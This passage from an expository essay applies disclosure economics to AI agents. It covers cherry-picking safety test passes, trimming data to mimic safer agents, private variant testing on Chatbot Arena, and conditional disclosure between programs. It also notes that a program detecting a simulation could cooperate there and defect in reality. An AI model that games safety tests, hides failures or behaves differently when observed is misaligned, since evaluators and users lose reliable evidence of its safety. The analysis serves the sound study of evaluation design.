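If a sender has evidence with probability $p = 0.9$ and showing it costs $c = 0.1$, senders with evidence stay silent below 0.35. The cut-off would be 0.24 with only the uncertainty about whether evidence exists, and 0.2 with only the cost.

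In this theory, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if no sender's disclosure cost exceeds its score, where the worst possible score is zero. If every sender is expected to disclose, the receiver can assume the worst of a silent one and rate it at zero, so each sender discloses as long as its score minus its cost is not negative. The condition fails when evidence is missing, and also when there is a fixed cost of 0.1, because a sender with a score of 0.05 would end up below zero by disclosing.

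But a positive cost does not always stop unraveling, although economists have often assumed that it does. If an issuer charges a tenth of the business its certificate brings in, a sender with score $x$ keeps $0.9x$ after disclosing. If the receiver rated silence at $v$, senders with scores up to $v/0.9$ would stay silent. Their average score would be $v/1.8$, which is less than $v$, so the receiver would have to keep lowering its estimate until it reached zero. Full disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium in this example, even though every sender pays the fee.

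The possibility of very bad outcomes can have the same effect. In an example from Bertomeu and colleagues, scores have no lower limit and follow a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Wherever the cut-off lies, the silent senders average at least one unit below it. If disclosure costs less than one unit, the sender at the cut-off always gains by disclosing, so no cut-off is stable. A safety measure that counted damage in dollars could have a tail like this, but a score that cannot fall below zero could not.

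Senders that cannot afford proof could in principle reveal their scores by wasting money. With a fixed cost of 0.1, a sender with a score of 0.05 could publicly spend 0.05 on an audit that proves nothing, and the receiver could take the spending as a sign of a score of 0.05. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when senders can spend money this way, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns every score. But that equilibrium leaves low scorers with nothing, whereas they would each get 0.1 if they all stayed silent. They seem to have little reason to settle on it, and the paper's own test for plausible equilibria selects the one with the most silence.

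The older models also predict that nobody discloses anything below the cut-off, but company managers often announce bad earnings forecasts. Random costs can explain this, because a manager with bad news may happen to have a low cost. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms. When earnings matched analysts' expectations, the fitted chance that the manager had issued a forecast was about 34%. It rose only to 38% when earnings were one standard deviation better.

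The estimated disclosure cost averaged 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0 around that average. Under the model's assumption of a normal distribution, about a third of costs are negative, meaning that the firm benefits from the act of disclosing, for instance by avoiding a lawsuit. These figures depend on the assumption that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with a range of average costs.

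### Whether to take the test

So far, senders have had or lacked evidence by chance. In practice, someone decides whether to run a test, and that decision depends on whether a bad result can be hidden. Suppose a sender does not know its own score but can learn and prove it by taking a test that costs $k$. If it doesn't like the result, it can hide that it took the test.

A sender that takes the test gets its score if the score is above $v$, and falls back on $v$ otherwise. Compared with taking no test, its average gain before costs is

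$$\int_v^1 (x - v)\,dx = \frac{(1-v)^2}{2}$$

The receiver's estimate of a silent sender's score is never above 0.5, so this gain is at least 0.125. If the test costs less than 0.125, every sender takes it. The receiver can work this out and knows that a silent sender is hiding a result, so unraveling reveals every score.

Now suppose a perfectly enforced law requires every tested sender to publish its result. The receiver can then infer that a silent sender took no test, and rates it at 0.5. A sender that takes the test also averages 0.5, but bears the cost of testing. No sender therefore takes the test, and the receiver loses the information the law was meant to reveal.

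Under such a duty, the sender can't expect to gain from even a free test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) started with free tests in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, an early analysis of testing and disclosure together.

More testing is not always better, though. Without information, the receiver's squared error averages 1/12, or about 0.083. If we weigh that error one for one against the cost of testing, a test is worth taking at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.1. When senders may hide their results, they all test at either cost. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) similarly concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people acquire too much information and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. He made an exception for buyers, who may need the freedom to keep silent. For example, a mining company would have little reason to look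 for copper if it had to tell the landowner what it found.

Polinsky and Shavell later found that voluntary disclosure can be the better rule for sellers as well. Their result differs from Shavell's earlier one because the two models make different assumptions about who profits from the information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) explain in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that the seller in Shavell's earlier model has all the bargaining power. That seller captures the full value of what a test reveals, so it tests the right amount under a duty to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm sells a risky product at one price to many customers and captures only part of that value (half of it, if demand is a straight line), so it usually tests too little when it has to publish everything.

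Letting firms hide results corrects this in two ways. A firm that gets bad results can hide them, and a firm that doesn't test is hurt by customers' suspicion that it tested and hid bad results. More firms therefore test, and customers see more good results. But customers never see the bad results, and they think worse of untested firms than those firms deserve. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when one rule is better than the other. They found that the choice doesn't matter if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then don't need to know the risk. Such compensation is similar to Grossman's full warranty.

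Whether a sender takes a test also depends on what it already suspects about the result. Bar-Gill and Porat describe a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, has some idea whether there is water under the foundations. Under a duty to disclose, owners of better houses may hire a surveyor just to avoid being confused with owners of worse ones. The operator of an AI agent is surely in a similar position, because it has watched the agent work. In the extreme case where the sender already knows its score, paying for a test is the same as paying a disclosure cost. Senders above $2k$ would then take the test and publish the result even under a duty. A duty to disclose should therefore discourage testing most for new agents, whose operators know little about them.

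An agent's incentive to take a test also depends on how the receiver treats untested agents. If the receiver refuses any agent with an expected score below 0.6, an untested agent has nothing to lose by taking the test, whether or not it must publish the result, and has a 40% chance of winning the contract. If the receiver accepts any agent at 0.4 or above, an untested agent already has the contract, and taking a test whose result it must publish can only lose it the contract.

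A receiver might ask whether the agent has taken a test and failed. Bar-Gill and Porat note that if the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. If it does not, the answer is cheap talk.

Enforcing a disclosure duty more strictly creates the same conflict. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) presents a model in which stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search for less information. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that when a seller who withholds an estimate owes the buyer damages, raising the damages or the chance of getting caught makes the seller disclose less often. This is presumably because a buyer who may receive compensation will pay more to a silent seller.

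### Which test to take

Senders often choose among several tests as well. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a sender that does not know its own quality, picks a test in private, and shows either the result or nothing. Any test may fail to produce a result, so a sender that shows nothing may have nothing to show. The receiver finds out which test the sender took only if the sender shows the result.

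In equilibrium, the sender picks the test that gives the receiver the lowest estimate of a silent sender's score, even though the sender may end up silent itself. Suppose two tests both reveal the exact score when they work, one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9. The estimates for silence are 0.41 and 0.24. If the receiver expected the less reliable test, a sender could secretly take the more reliable one, show any score above 0.41, and otherwise stay silent, so that the receiver would think the less reliable test might have failed. The receiver's estimate of that sender would average 0.57 instead of 0.5. Once all senders did this and the receiver came to expect it, the estimate for silence would drop to 0.24 and the average would return to 0.5. A sender that went back to the less reliable test would then average only 0.38.

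Choosing tests privately therefore pushes senders towards reliable and accurate ones, which is good for the receiver, but it does so only near the cut-off. A sender with a score of 0.7 will show its result whether the certificate reads "0.7" or "above 0.24", and the receiver's estimate for a silent sender is the same in both cases. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that senders will prefer pass-or-fail tests if these are cheaper or more likely to produce a result.

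Senders also choose a pass mark that is too low. They choose the mark that minimises the receiver's estimate for silent agents, and this mark equals the estimate itself. For a test that works nine times in ten, it is 0.24. The receiver's estimates would be most accurate with a mark halfway between its estimate for agents that pass and its estimate for silent ones, which in this example is 0.54. A mark of 0.24 removes 37% of the receiver's initial uncertainty, measured by the variance, while a mark of 0.54 removes 62%. A more reliable test makes the problem worse. If it works 99 times in a hundred, senders choose a mark of 0.09, which 91% of agents can pass. A regulator can improve on this by setting a minimum pass mark, because senders will then choose exactly that minimum.

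When the cost of testing differs between senders, those that can test cheaply profit at the expense of the rest. In an example from DeMarzo and colleagues, half of all sellers have a good asset, worth 1, and the others have a bad one, worth 0. Testing costs 0.20 on average. About 47% of sellers take the test, and they receive 0.57 on average before costs, while the market pays 0.44 to anyone who shows nothing. Without tests, every seller would get 0.50. Sellers whose test costs less than about 0.07 do better than that. Those with costs between 0.07 and 0.13 also test and end up with less than 0.50, but they would get even less if they didn't test. Raising the pass mark slightly above the one sellers choose makes prices more accurate and means fewer sellers pay for a test.

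These results assume that senders know nothing about themselves when they choose a test. DeMarzo and colleagues also examined senders with some private knowledge, and found an equilibrium in which those with reason to be confident choose tests that are harder to pass, while those with bad news about themselves still choose an easy test. A receiver that sees a pass should therefore check how demanding the test was, since an agent that expected to do well could have chosen a harder one.

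## What can an agent gain by showing only its best results?

Passing a hard test is weak evidence if the sender could take the test repeatedly and hide the failures. Suppose a safe agent passes each run of a safety test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe agent with probability 0.5, and the runs are independent. Half of all agents are safe, and the hotel's agent asks for three passes. If every agent runs the test exactly three times, 73% of safe agents and 12.5% of unsafe ones qualify. An agent with three passes is then safe with probability 0.85.

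Now suppose every agent runs the test ten times in private and shows any three passes. Almost all safe agents qualify, but so do 94.5% of unsafe ones, since an unsafe agent fails to qualify only if it passes two runs or fewer. A receiver that still believes each agent ran the test only three times will put the probability of safety at 0.85 when it is really 0.51, so the three passes are almost worthless as evidence of safety. This is *cherry-picking*, showing favourable results from a larger set whose size the receiver does not know. Checking signatures does not help, because every certificate is genuine. An unsafe agent needs only six runs on average to collect three passes, compared with 3.3 for a safe agent.

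A receiver that knows the agent ran the test ten times can correct for the selection. The agent would show any further passes it had, so the receiver can count every missing result as a failure. An unsafe agent is about 13,000 times as likely as a safe one to pass exactly three runs out of ten. The receiver can instead ask for eight passes, which 93% of safe agents and 5.5% of unsafe ones can show. When the receiver knows the number of runs, ten are much more useful to it than three. If it has access to the agent, it could also ignore the certificates and run the test three times itself.

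### When some results may not exist

Treating every missing result as a failure is too harsh if some tests were never run. Earlier work considered uncertainty about whether a single piece of evidence exists. Hyun Song Shin extended this to uncertainty about how much good and bad news a sender has. In the equilibrium he described, the sender shows all the good news and hides all the bad.

Suppose each of an agent's tools is safe with probability 0.8, and the agent's operator has tested each one with probability 0.5 and publishes only the good results. A tool can lack a published result in three ways: it is safe and untested (probability 0.4), unsafe and untested (0.1), or unsafe with a hidden result (0.1). The receiver should therefore lower its estimate that such a tool is safe from 0.8 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

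A short list of good results also leaves the receiver less certain. The standard deviation of the number of safe tools is 0.94 if the operator publishes results for six tools and 1.33 if it publishes results for two. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) similarly predicts that returns in financial markets will vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one. *News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin, 1994) predicts that firms whose disclosures lean more towards good news will have lower share prices relative to their earnings.

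### Passing for an agent with less data

The receiver in Shin's setting knows how many items there could be, but receivers often don't. Suppose that in the earlier safety test, half of the operators can do up to three runs and the other half up to ten, regardless of how safe their agents are. The sender's payoff is the receiver's estimate of the probability that the agent is safe.

An agent that passed seven runs out of ten does better by showing only three passes, so that it looks like an agent that ran the test three times and passed every time. Only an agent with ten runs could have seven passes, so if it showed all seven, the receiver would infer three failures and put the probability of safety at 0.33. In one equilibrium, every agent with three to seven passes out of ten shows three, and agents with eight or more show them all.

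| Agent's record | Estimate if the receiver knew the number of runs | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 passes in 3 runs | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 5 passes in 10 runs | less than 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 7 passes in 10 runs | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 8 passes in 10 runs | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A small operator with a clean record loses the most. It has shown all its results but cannot prove that it has, and the receiver discounts them because larger operators imitate a clean record by showing only their best results.

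Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds the same pattern in very large datasets. The sender can drop any observations, and in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, it trims its data until they look like the complete data of a better sender. For example, an unsafe agent with 1,000 runs has about 500 passes and 500 failures. If it keeps all the passes and only 56 failures, it has a 90% pass rate over 556 runs, which is what a safe agent with 556 runs would show. The agent has to drop almost half of its runs to do this, so the size of a dataset is also evidence. If the receiver knows that nobody can run more than 1,000 tests, a 90% pass rate over 600 runs shows that the agent is safe.

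When senders show only their best results, those with a lot of bad data gain and those with little data or good data lose, compared with when the receiver sees everything. Senders can imitate each other more when the receiver is less certain how much data they have. Gao shows that if the receiver knows the amount, every attempt to mislead it fails and senders reveal everything.

### Why a sender might show a failure

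The imitator in the last example shows 56 failures, although it could have hidden them all. Wioletta Dziuda gave one reason in 2011. Suppose some senders are honest and always show everything. Their reports normally contain some unfavourable facts, so a receiver trusts a mixed report more than a spotless one. A strategic sender then includes a few bad results to look honest. A safe agent would pass 20 runs in a row only 12% of the time, so an agent that shows only 20 passes might well look suspicious. This reason for showing failures disappears as honest senders become rarer.

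*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) gives another reason to disclose bad results, one that doesn't depend on any sender being honest. A new hedge fund trades with its own money before it takes outside investors, who do not know when it began. The manager can cut off the early part of the trading record but cannot remove single weeks from the middle. If investors took records at face value, the manager would do best to show the recent stretch with the largest surplus of good weeks over bad ones. But if every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of silence that a manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good would rather show them. In equilibrium, some managers therefore disclose early bad weeks that they could have cut, and investors treat them no worse for it. An agent's activity log would work similarly if the operator could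 choose where it starts but could not delete entries after that.

### Who should choose the result

If a receiver has time to check only one result, it matters who picks it. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a sender that can verify only some of its information. They showed that rules limiting the sender's choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative.

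The difficulty of the test is one such circumstance. Suppose each agent takes three tests and the receiver sees one result. Either a rule determines in advance which test's result is shown, or the sender picks its best result and the receiver knows this. The table shows how much of the receiver's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, the result removes.

| Pass rates for safe and unsafe agents | Rule names the test | Sender picks its best result |
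|---|---|---|
| Easy test: 90% and 50% | 19% | 7% |
| Hard test: 50% and 10% | 19% | 37% |

With the easy test, 87.5% of unsafe agents pass at least once in three attempts, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. With the hard test, 27% of unsafe agents do, compared with 87.5% of safe ones. The receiver learns more from the sender's best result than from a result chosen in advance, and not much less than the 44% it would learn from seeing all three.

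Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when this happens for numerical results. Each observation is the true value plus random noise. A researcher collects $k$ observations and shows the evaluator the $n$ highest, which may be more or less informative than $n$ picked at random. If the evaluator knows $k$, it can correct for the highest results being too high on average. How informative they are then depends on how much they scatter.

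With normally distributed noise, the best of ten observations is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, but its spread is 41% smaller than that of a single random observation. The evaluator can subtract the 1.5 and get a more precise measurement. With exponential noise, where very high values are more common, the spread of the best of ten is 24% larger. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selection always helps the evaluator in the normal case and always hurts it in the exponential one. The Gumbel distribution falls between the two. Picking the best result shifts it upwards without changing its shape, so selection makes no difference to the evaluator and the researcher gains nothing from the extra observations.

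The general condition for a single reported observation can be stated in terms of $F$, the distribution function of the noise. Selection helps at every $k$ if and only if

$$\log\bigl(-\log F(x)\bigr)\ \text{is concave in } x,$$

and it hurts at every $k$ if and only if the same expression is convex. For the Gumbel distribution it is a straight line.

This result assumes that the number of reported observations is fixed and that the evaluator knows $k$. An evaluator that could see all $k$ would never be worse off. Uncertainty about $k$ tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected sample can still be better than a random one. Selection can even help an evaluator that does not suspect it, if that evaluator is strongly inclined to reject. It accepts more often than it should given what it believes, but the good candidates it gains can outweigh the bad ones. This is a weak reason to trust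 unknown agents, because accepting one bad agent can do more harm than accepting several good ones does good.

### A public test followed by secret ones

A developer could try to avoid all this suspicion by announcing one test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, ask whether that works when the developer can run more tests afterwards. Their motivating case is the drug company that registers some trials in advance and later runs others that it did not register. The game goes as follows:

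1. The sender does not yet know whether its agent is safe. It publicly chooses a test, and everyone sees the result.
2. The sender privately learns the maximum number of further tests it can run, which we can call its capacity.
3. It runs as many of these as it likes, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and shows any of the results it wants. The receiver sees no trace of the others.
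4. The receiver decides how to treat the agent.

In their main example, adapted here to the hotel, the receiver gives an agent no guest records if the probability that it is safe is below 1/3, some records if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and all of them if it is higher. These outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are safe. If senders could run only the public test, their best choice would be one that passes all 20 safe agents and 40 of the 80 unsafe ones. One third of the agents that pass would then be safe, just enough for partial access. The average payoff would be 60 × 2/100 = 1.2, twice the 0.6 from a test that revealed which agents are safe.

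Now suppose half of the senders can secretly run one more test after their agent has passed. The test reveals whether the agent is safe, and the sender can show the result only if it is. This can raise the sender's payoff from 2 to 3 and apparently cannot lower it. But if every sender that can do this does it, ten safe agents prove their safety and leave the group, and only ten of the 50 that remain are safe. The probability of safety in that group is 0.2, so the receiver should refuse every agent in it, and the sender's original plan fails. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of this example gives senders an average of 1.2.

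This happens only when two conditions hold. The first is that the receiver is unsure how many tests the sender can run. If the receiver knew that the sender could run at most five more tests, the sender could run five pointless ones and show all five results to prove that it had hidden nothing, as in the ten-test example. The sender would then get the full value of its commitment in every equilibrium.

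The sender might also gain from revealing more after its ideal public test. Dai and colleagues call the receiver's belief *non-credible* if, in some state the belief allows, the sender would rather prove that state than leave the belief unchanged. In the example, every probability strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because a sender with a safe agent could get 3 by proving that the agent is safe. When the sender always prefers a higher action and better states justify higher actions, the sender can keep the value of commitment under any uncertainty about capacity if and only if its ideal public test never leads to a non-credible belief.

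The prosecutor discussed earlier meets this condition. After the incriminating signal, the judge convicts, and the prosecutor cannot get more than a conviction. After the other signal, the judge is certain of innocence, so further investigation cannot prove guilt. Secret investigations therefore need not leave this prosecutor worse off. The same is true of an agent seeking a contract that the receiver can only grant or refuse, but not of an agent that could get more access by looking even safer.

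The proof compares senders with different capacities. A sender with room for six extra tests can copy one with room for five, then use the sixth to reveal the truth whenever the receiver holds a non-credible belief, and show the result only if it helps. If the equilibrium stayed close to the ideal plan, each additional test would raise the sender's payoff by at least a fixed amount. With enough capacities, the payoff would exceed the maximum possible, a contradiction. The argument works only if many capacities each have a real chance of occurring. If the receiver is almost certain of one particular capacity, the sender can get nearly the full value of commitment in some equilibrium.

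Even near-certainty does not guarantee that outcome. If there is a tiny chance of every capacity, however large, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes that the sender has hidden the worst possible result. The sender then chooses a public test that reveals everything. In the hotel example, senders get 0.6 instead of 1.2 in this equilibrium. The receiver does much better, since it gains nothing on average from granting partial access to a group that only just qualifies. Secret testing can therefore leave the receiver better informed if the sender can offer a fully revealing public test, which was not available in the example with three passes.

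In independent work in 2025, Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart reached a conclusion more favourable to senders. They found that some equilibrium preserves the value of commitment in a class of cases that includes this example. The results differ because Arieli and Stewart use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets the receiver disregard conclusive proof of safety when it did not expect that evidence. This removes the sender's temptation to run a secret test. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept the proof, which seems more reasonable for evidence that nobody can fake.

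### Private testing on a public leaderboard

AI developers have been able to cherry-pick scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into scores and a public ranking. The scores measure user preference rather than safety, but developers have the same incentive to show only the good ones.

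Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million such comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a provider could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish the score of only the one it released. In a sample of comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

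The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the models behind them are identical. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also tested the effect on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

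LMArena, the operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also said that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

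LMArena is right that the two identical copies do not show much. With margins of about 20 points either way, identical models would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But the same noise means a provider can gain by choosing among many variants. If 27 identical models had margins that wide, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's point about new votes answers this concern well, because the published model keeps collecting votes and the error shrinks. If the provider instead picks a variant that users do prefer, the higher score is accurate for that model. It misleads only if people take it as a measure of the provider's general ability, or if the provider releases a different model.

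The second of these became a problem with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was a customised version tuned to human preferences. The operator added the publicly released version separately and said it would update its policies.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither change. Its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets providers test multiple variants privately. Arena sends them the results and removes the anonymous models afterwards. A provider can also withdraw an unreleased model before its rating stabilises, but it can't stop the test of a public one. For models that first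 appear on Arena, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release.

The labelling did change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 the score of a model that its provider first tested anonymously is tagged "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. Readers can tell from the tag that the score may be lucky, but not whether the model was the only one tested or the best of 27. Private tests are common enough for that to matter. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside just over 400 public ones.

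In October 2026 Arena added a safety rating, the Alignment Index. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes it as measuring unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having completed a task in real use. A score that keeps updating after release is harder to cherry-pick than the signed result of a single test, because a flattering result stands until somebody runs the test again.

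## What if disclosure exposes a weakness or needs another party's consent?

So far, any downside of disclosure has been fixed in advance. But evidence can also help the receiver do harm, and the downside then depends on what the receiver does. A full security report on the rebooking agent would show how well it resists malicious instructions and which ones it still obeys. The hotel's agent has secrets too, such as how urgently it needs help, so each agent is both a sender and a receiver.

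In *Strategic Information Revelation*, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) studied players who can make certifiable statements about their private information before they play a game against one another. They found conditions under which all players reveal all their private information. In a typical case, two firms sell the same product, each knows only its own production cost, and they simultaneously choose how much to produce.

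Suppose the price is 120 minus the total quantity. Both firms know that firm B's cost per unit is 30, but only firm A knows whether its own is 0 or 30, which are equally likely. If A proves that its cost is 0, B produces 20 units and A earns 2,500. If B has to guess, it produces 25 and A earns about 2,256. A therefore discloses when its cost is 0, so B concludes from A's silence that A's cost is 30. A then earns 900, instead of the 1,056 it would earn if B were still guessing. When both costs are private, each firm reasons this way about the other.

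What the other side infers from silence depends on how it will use the information. If the firms sold slightly different products and competed on price, A would want to appear to have a high cost, because B would then expect a high price from A and raise its own. B would therefore take silence as a sign of a low cost. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compared competition on quantity with competition on price, and used the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a firm suffers when others use its information to their advantage.

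### Who wants to pass as whom

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, found a general way to work out whom to suspect. Draw a point for each type of sender, and an arrow from type $t$ to type $s$ if $t$ would gain by passing as $s$:

$$t \to s \quad\text{if}\quad v(s \mid t) > v(t \mid t)$$

Here $v(s \mid t)$ is the payoff of a sender of type $t$ when everyone else is convinced that it is type $s$. In the five-grade example, an arrow runs from each grade to every higher grade.

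A receiver that gets a vague message, or none, should attribute it to a type that no other possible sender of that message wants to pass as. Nobody then gains by being vague. If the arrows form no cycle, any finite group contains such a type. Start with any member of the group, and if another member wants to pass as it, move to that one. Without a cycle this walk never returns to a type it has left, so it ends at a type that nobody wants to imitate. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with full disclosure then exists, as long as every type can prove exactly what it is. (Somewhat weaker evidence can also be enough.)

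Other equilibria may exist. The accept-or-refuse game also has no cycle, but one of its equilibria admits every agent with a score of 0.2 or more.

Cycles arise when the receiver does not know what the sender wants. In an example adapted from Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser has a test result that shows which of two booking systems, A or B, is safer for the hotel. It can show or withhold the result, and it secretly earns a commission on one of the systems. The hotel gains 1 if it picks the safer system and loses 1 otherwise. The adviser gains 1 if the hotel picks the system that pays the commission and loses 1 otherwise.

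An adviser paid by A that holds evidence for B wants the hotel to mistake it for one paid by B that holds evidence for A, and vice versa. The hotel cannot respond to silence in a way that deters both. If it picks B, advisers paid by B hide evidence for A. If it tosses a coin, both kinds of conflicted adviser prefer silence, which gives them 0 on average, to disclosure, which gives them −1.

Full disclosure is still possible here if the hotel can reject both systems. The hotel must like rejecting both at least as much as choosing by coin toss, and the adviser must like it less than seeing the wrong system chosen. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet tested such games in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* and found that receivers did better without a cycle and senders did better with one.

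### A strong country with a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a model of war to show how a weakness can keep a strong player from revealing its strength. Two countries dispute a territory. The challenger proposes a split, and if the defender refuses, they fight. The challenger does not know whether the defender's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also see the defender's weak point, which the challenger could then attack.

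The paper uses symbols, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose a strong defender wins a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the chance that the defender is strong is 25%. A strong defender then expects 0.6 from a war and a weak one 0.2. If the challenger offers 0.6, either defender accepts and the challenger keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, only a weak defender accepts, and the challenger averages 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The challenger therefore offers 0.2, and war follows whenever the defender is strong.

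The weak point is in one of two places, which the challenger considers equally likely. If the challenger strikes the right place, it gains 0.1 and the defender loses 0.2. If it strikes the wrong place, it loses 0.2, so it will not strike on a guess. A strong defender that admits the inspectors gets an offer of 0.6 but then loses 0.2 to the strike, which leaves it with 0.4. It prefers to stay silent and fight, because that leaves it with 0.6.

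In the terms of Hagenbach and colleagues, the weak point creates a cycle. A defender vulnerable at the first location would like to pass as one vulnerable at the second, and vice versa, so there is no worst type to which the challenger can attribute silence.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*, a commitment to reveal private information only if the other party's commitments meet stated terms. The defender admits inspectors only if the challenger has committed not to attack and to offer a share equal to the defender's chance of winning, so neither side has a reason to fight.

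| Outcome | Strong defender | Weak defender | Challenger's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, war if the defender is strong | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Conditional disclosure, shares of 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Conditional disclosure, shares of 0.63 and 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| The least that each can be held to | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the challenger does worse under the paper's terms than it did with the risk of war. It accepts them only because the defender can commit to fight over any other offer, and fighting would leave the challenger with 0.50. The third row shows terms that make everyone better off.

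### What agreed devices can achieve

The general model replaces the countries with any number of players. Each player submits a *device* that decides what to disclose and how to act, depending on the other players' devices. Suppose the players agree on a device to carry out a plan. This device discloses its owner's information only to players that also submitted it. If all players submitted it, it follows the plan. Otherwise, it punishes the player that did not.

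DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if some joint plan produces it and every player $j$, whatever its type $t_j$, gets at least what it could secure under punishment:

$$x_j(t_j) \;\ge\; \max_{a_j}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_j(t, a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))\,\bigr]$$

On the right, the other players carry out a punishment $\tau_{-j}$ that can depend on their own types $t_{-j}$, and player $j$ chooses its best action $a_j$ without knowing those types.

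The proof follows from how the device works. If every player uses it, they all learn each other's types and can carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose their types to one another and can coordinate the punishment, but the deviator learns nothing. The deviator therefore gets no more than the right-hand side and has no reason to deviate. Conversely, a player promised less than the right-hand side would submit a device that takes its best action.

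Withholding information from the deviator is essential. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punishers open to exploitation and makes fewer outcomes possible. Evidence also matters, because players without it must be willing to report their types honestly. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can commit but cannot prove anything, and the honesty requirement rules out the peace terms above because a weak defender would claim to be strong.

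Conditional disclosure can also help when neither side has a weak point. Suppose two firms compete for a prize and both lose what they spend, as in lobbying. Each knows only how much the prize is worth to itself, and this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each spends half the square of that value. Together they spend 1/3 on average for a prize worth an average of 2/3 to the winner. With agreed devices, they could disclose their values to each other and let the firm with the higher value win while spending almost nothing.

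The theorem allows a wide range of outcomes and does not determine which one the players will choose. Some depend on threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. For example, the challenger can limit a strong defender to 0.50 only by striking one of the two places at random, and the challenger loses 0.05 on average by doing so.

### Programs that read each other

The agreed device recognises other devices by their identity because a rule such as "I disclose if you disclose" would be circular, with each side waiting for the other. But matching identities is brittle. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies form a *program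 equilibrium*, but a trivial difference in the code would end the cooperation.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version depends on the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The random cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this to private information. Their program discloses to another program if, in simulation, that program also discloses and keeps to the plan. A shared random signal makes all copies stop simulating at the same depth. Each program has no access to its depth in the chain of simulations, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

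The random cooperation also makes the program slightly exploitable. If $\bar u$ is the largest payoff in the game, a deviator can gain at most

$$\delta = \bar u\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1\bigr]$$

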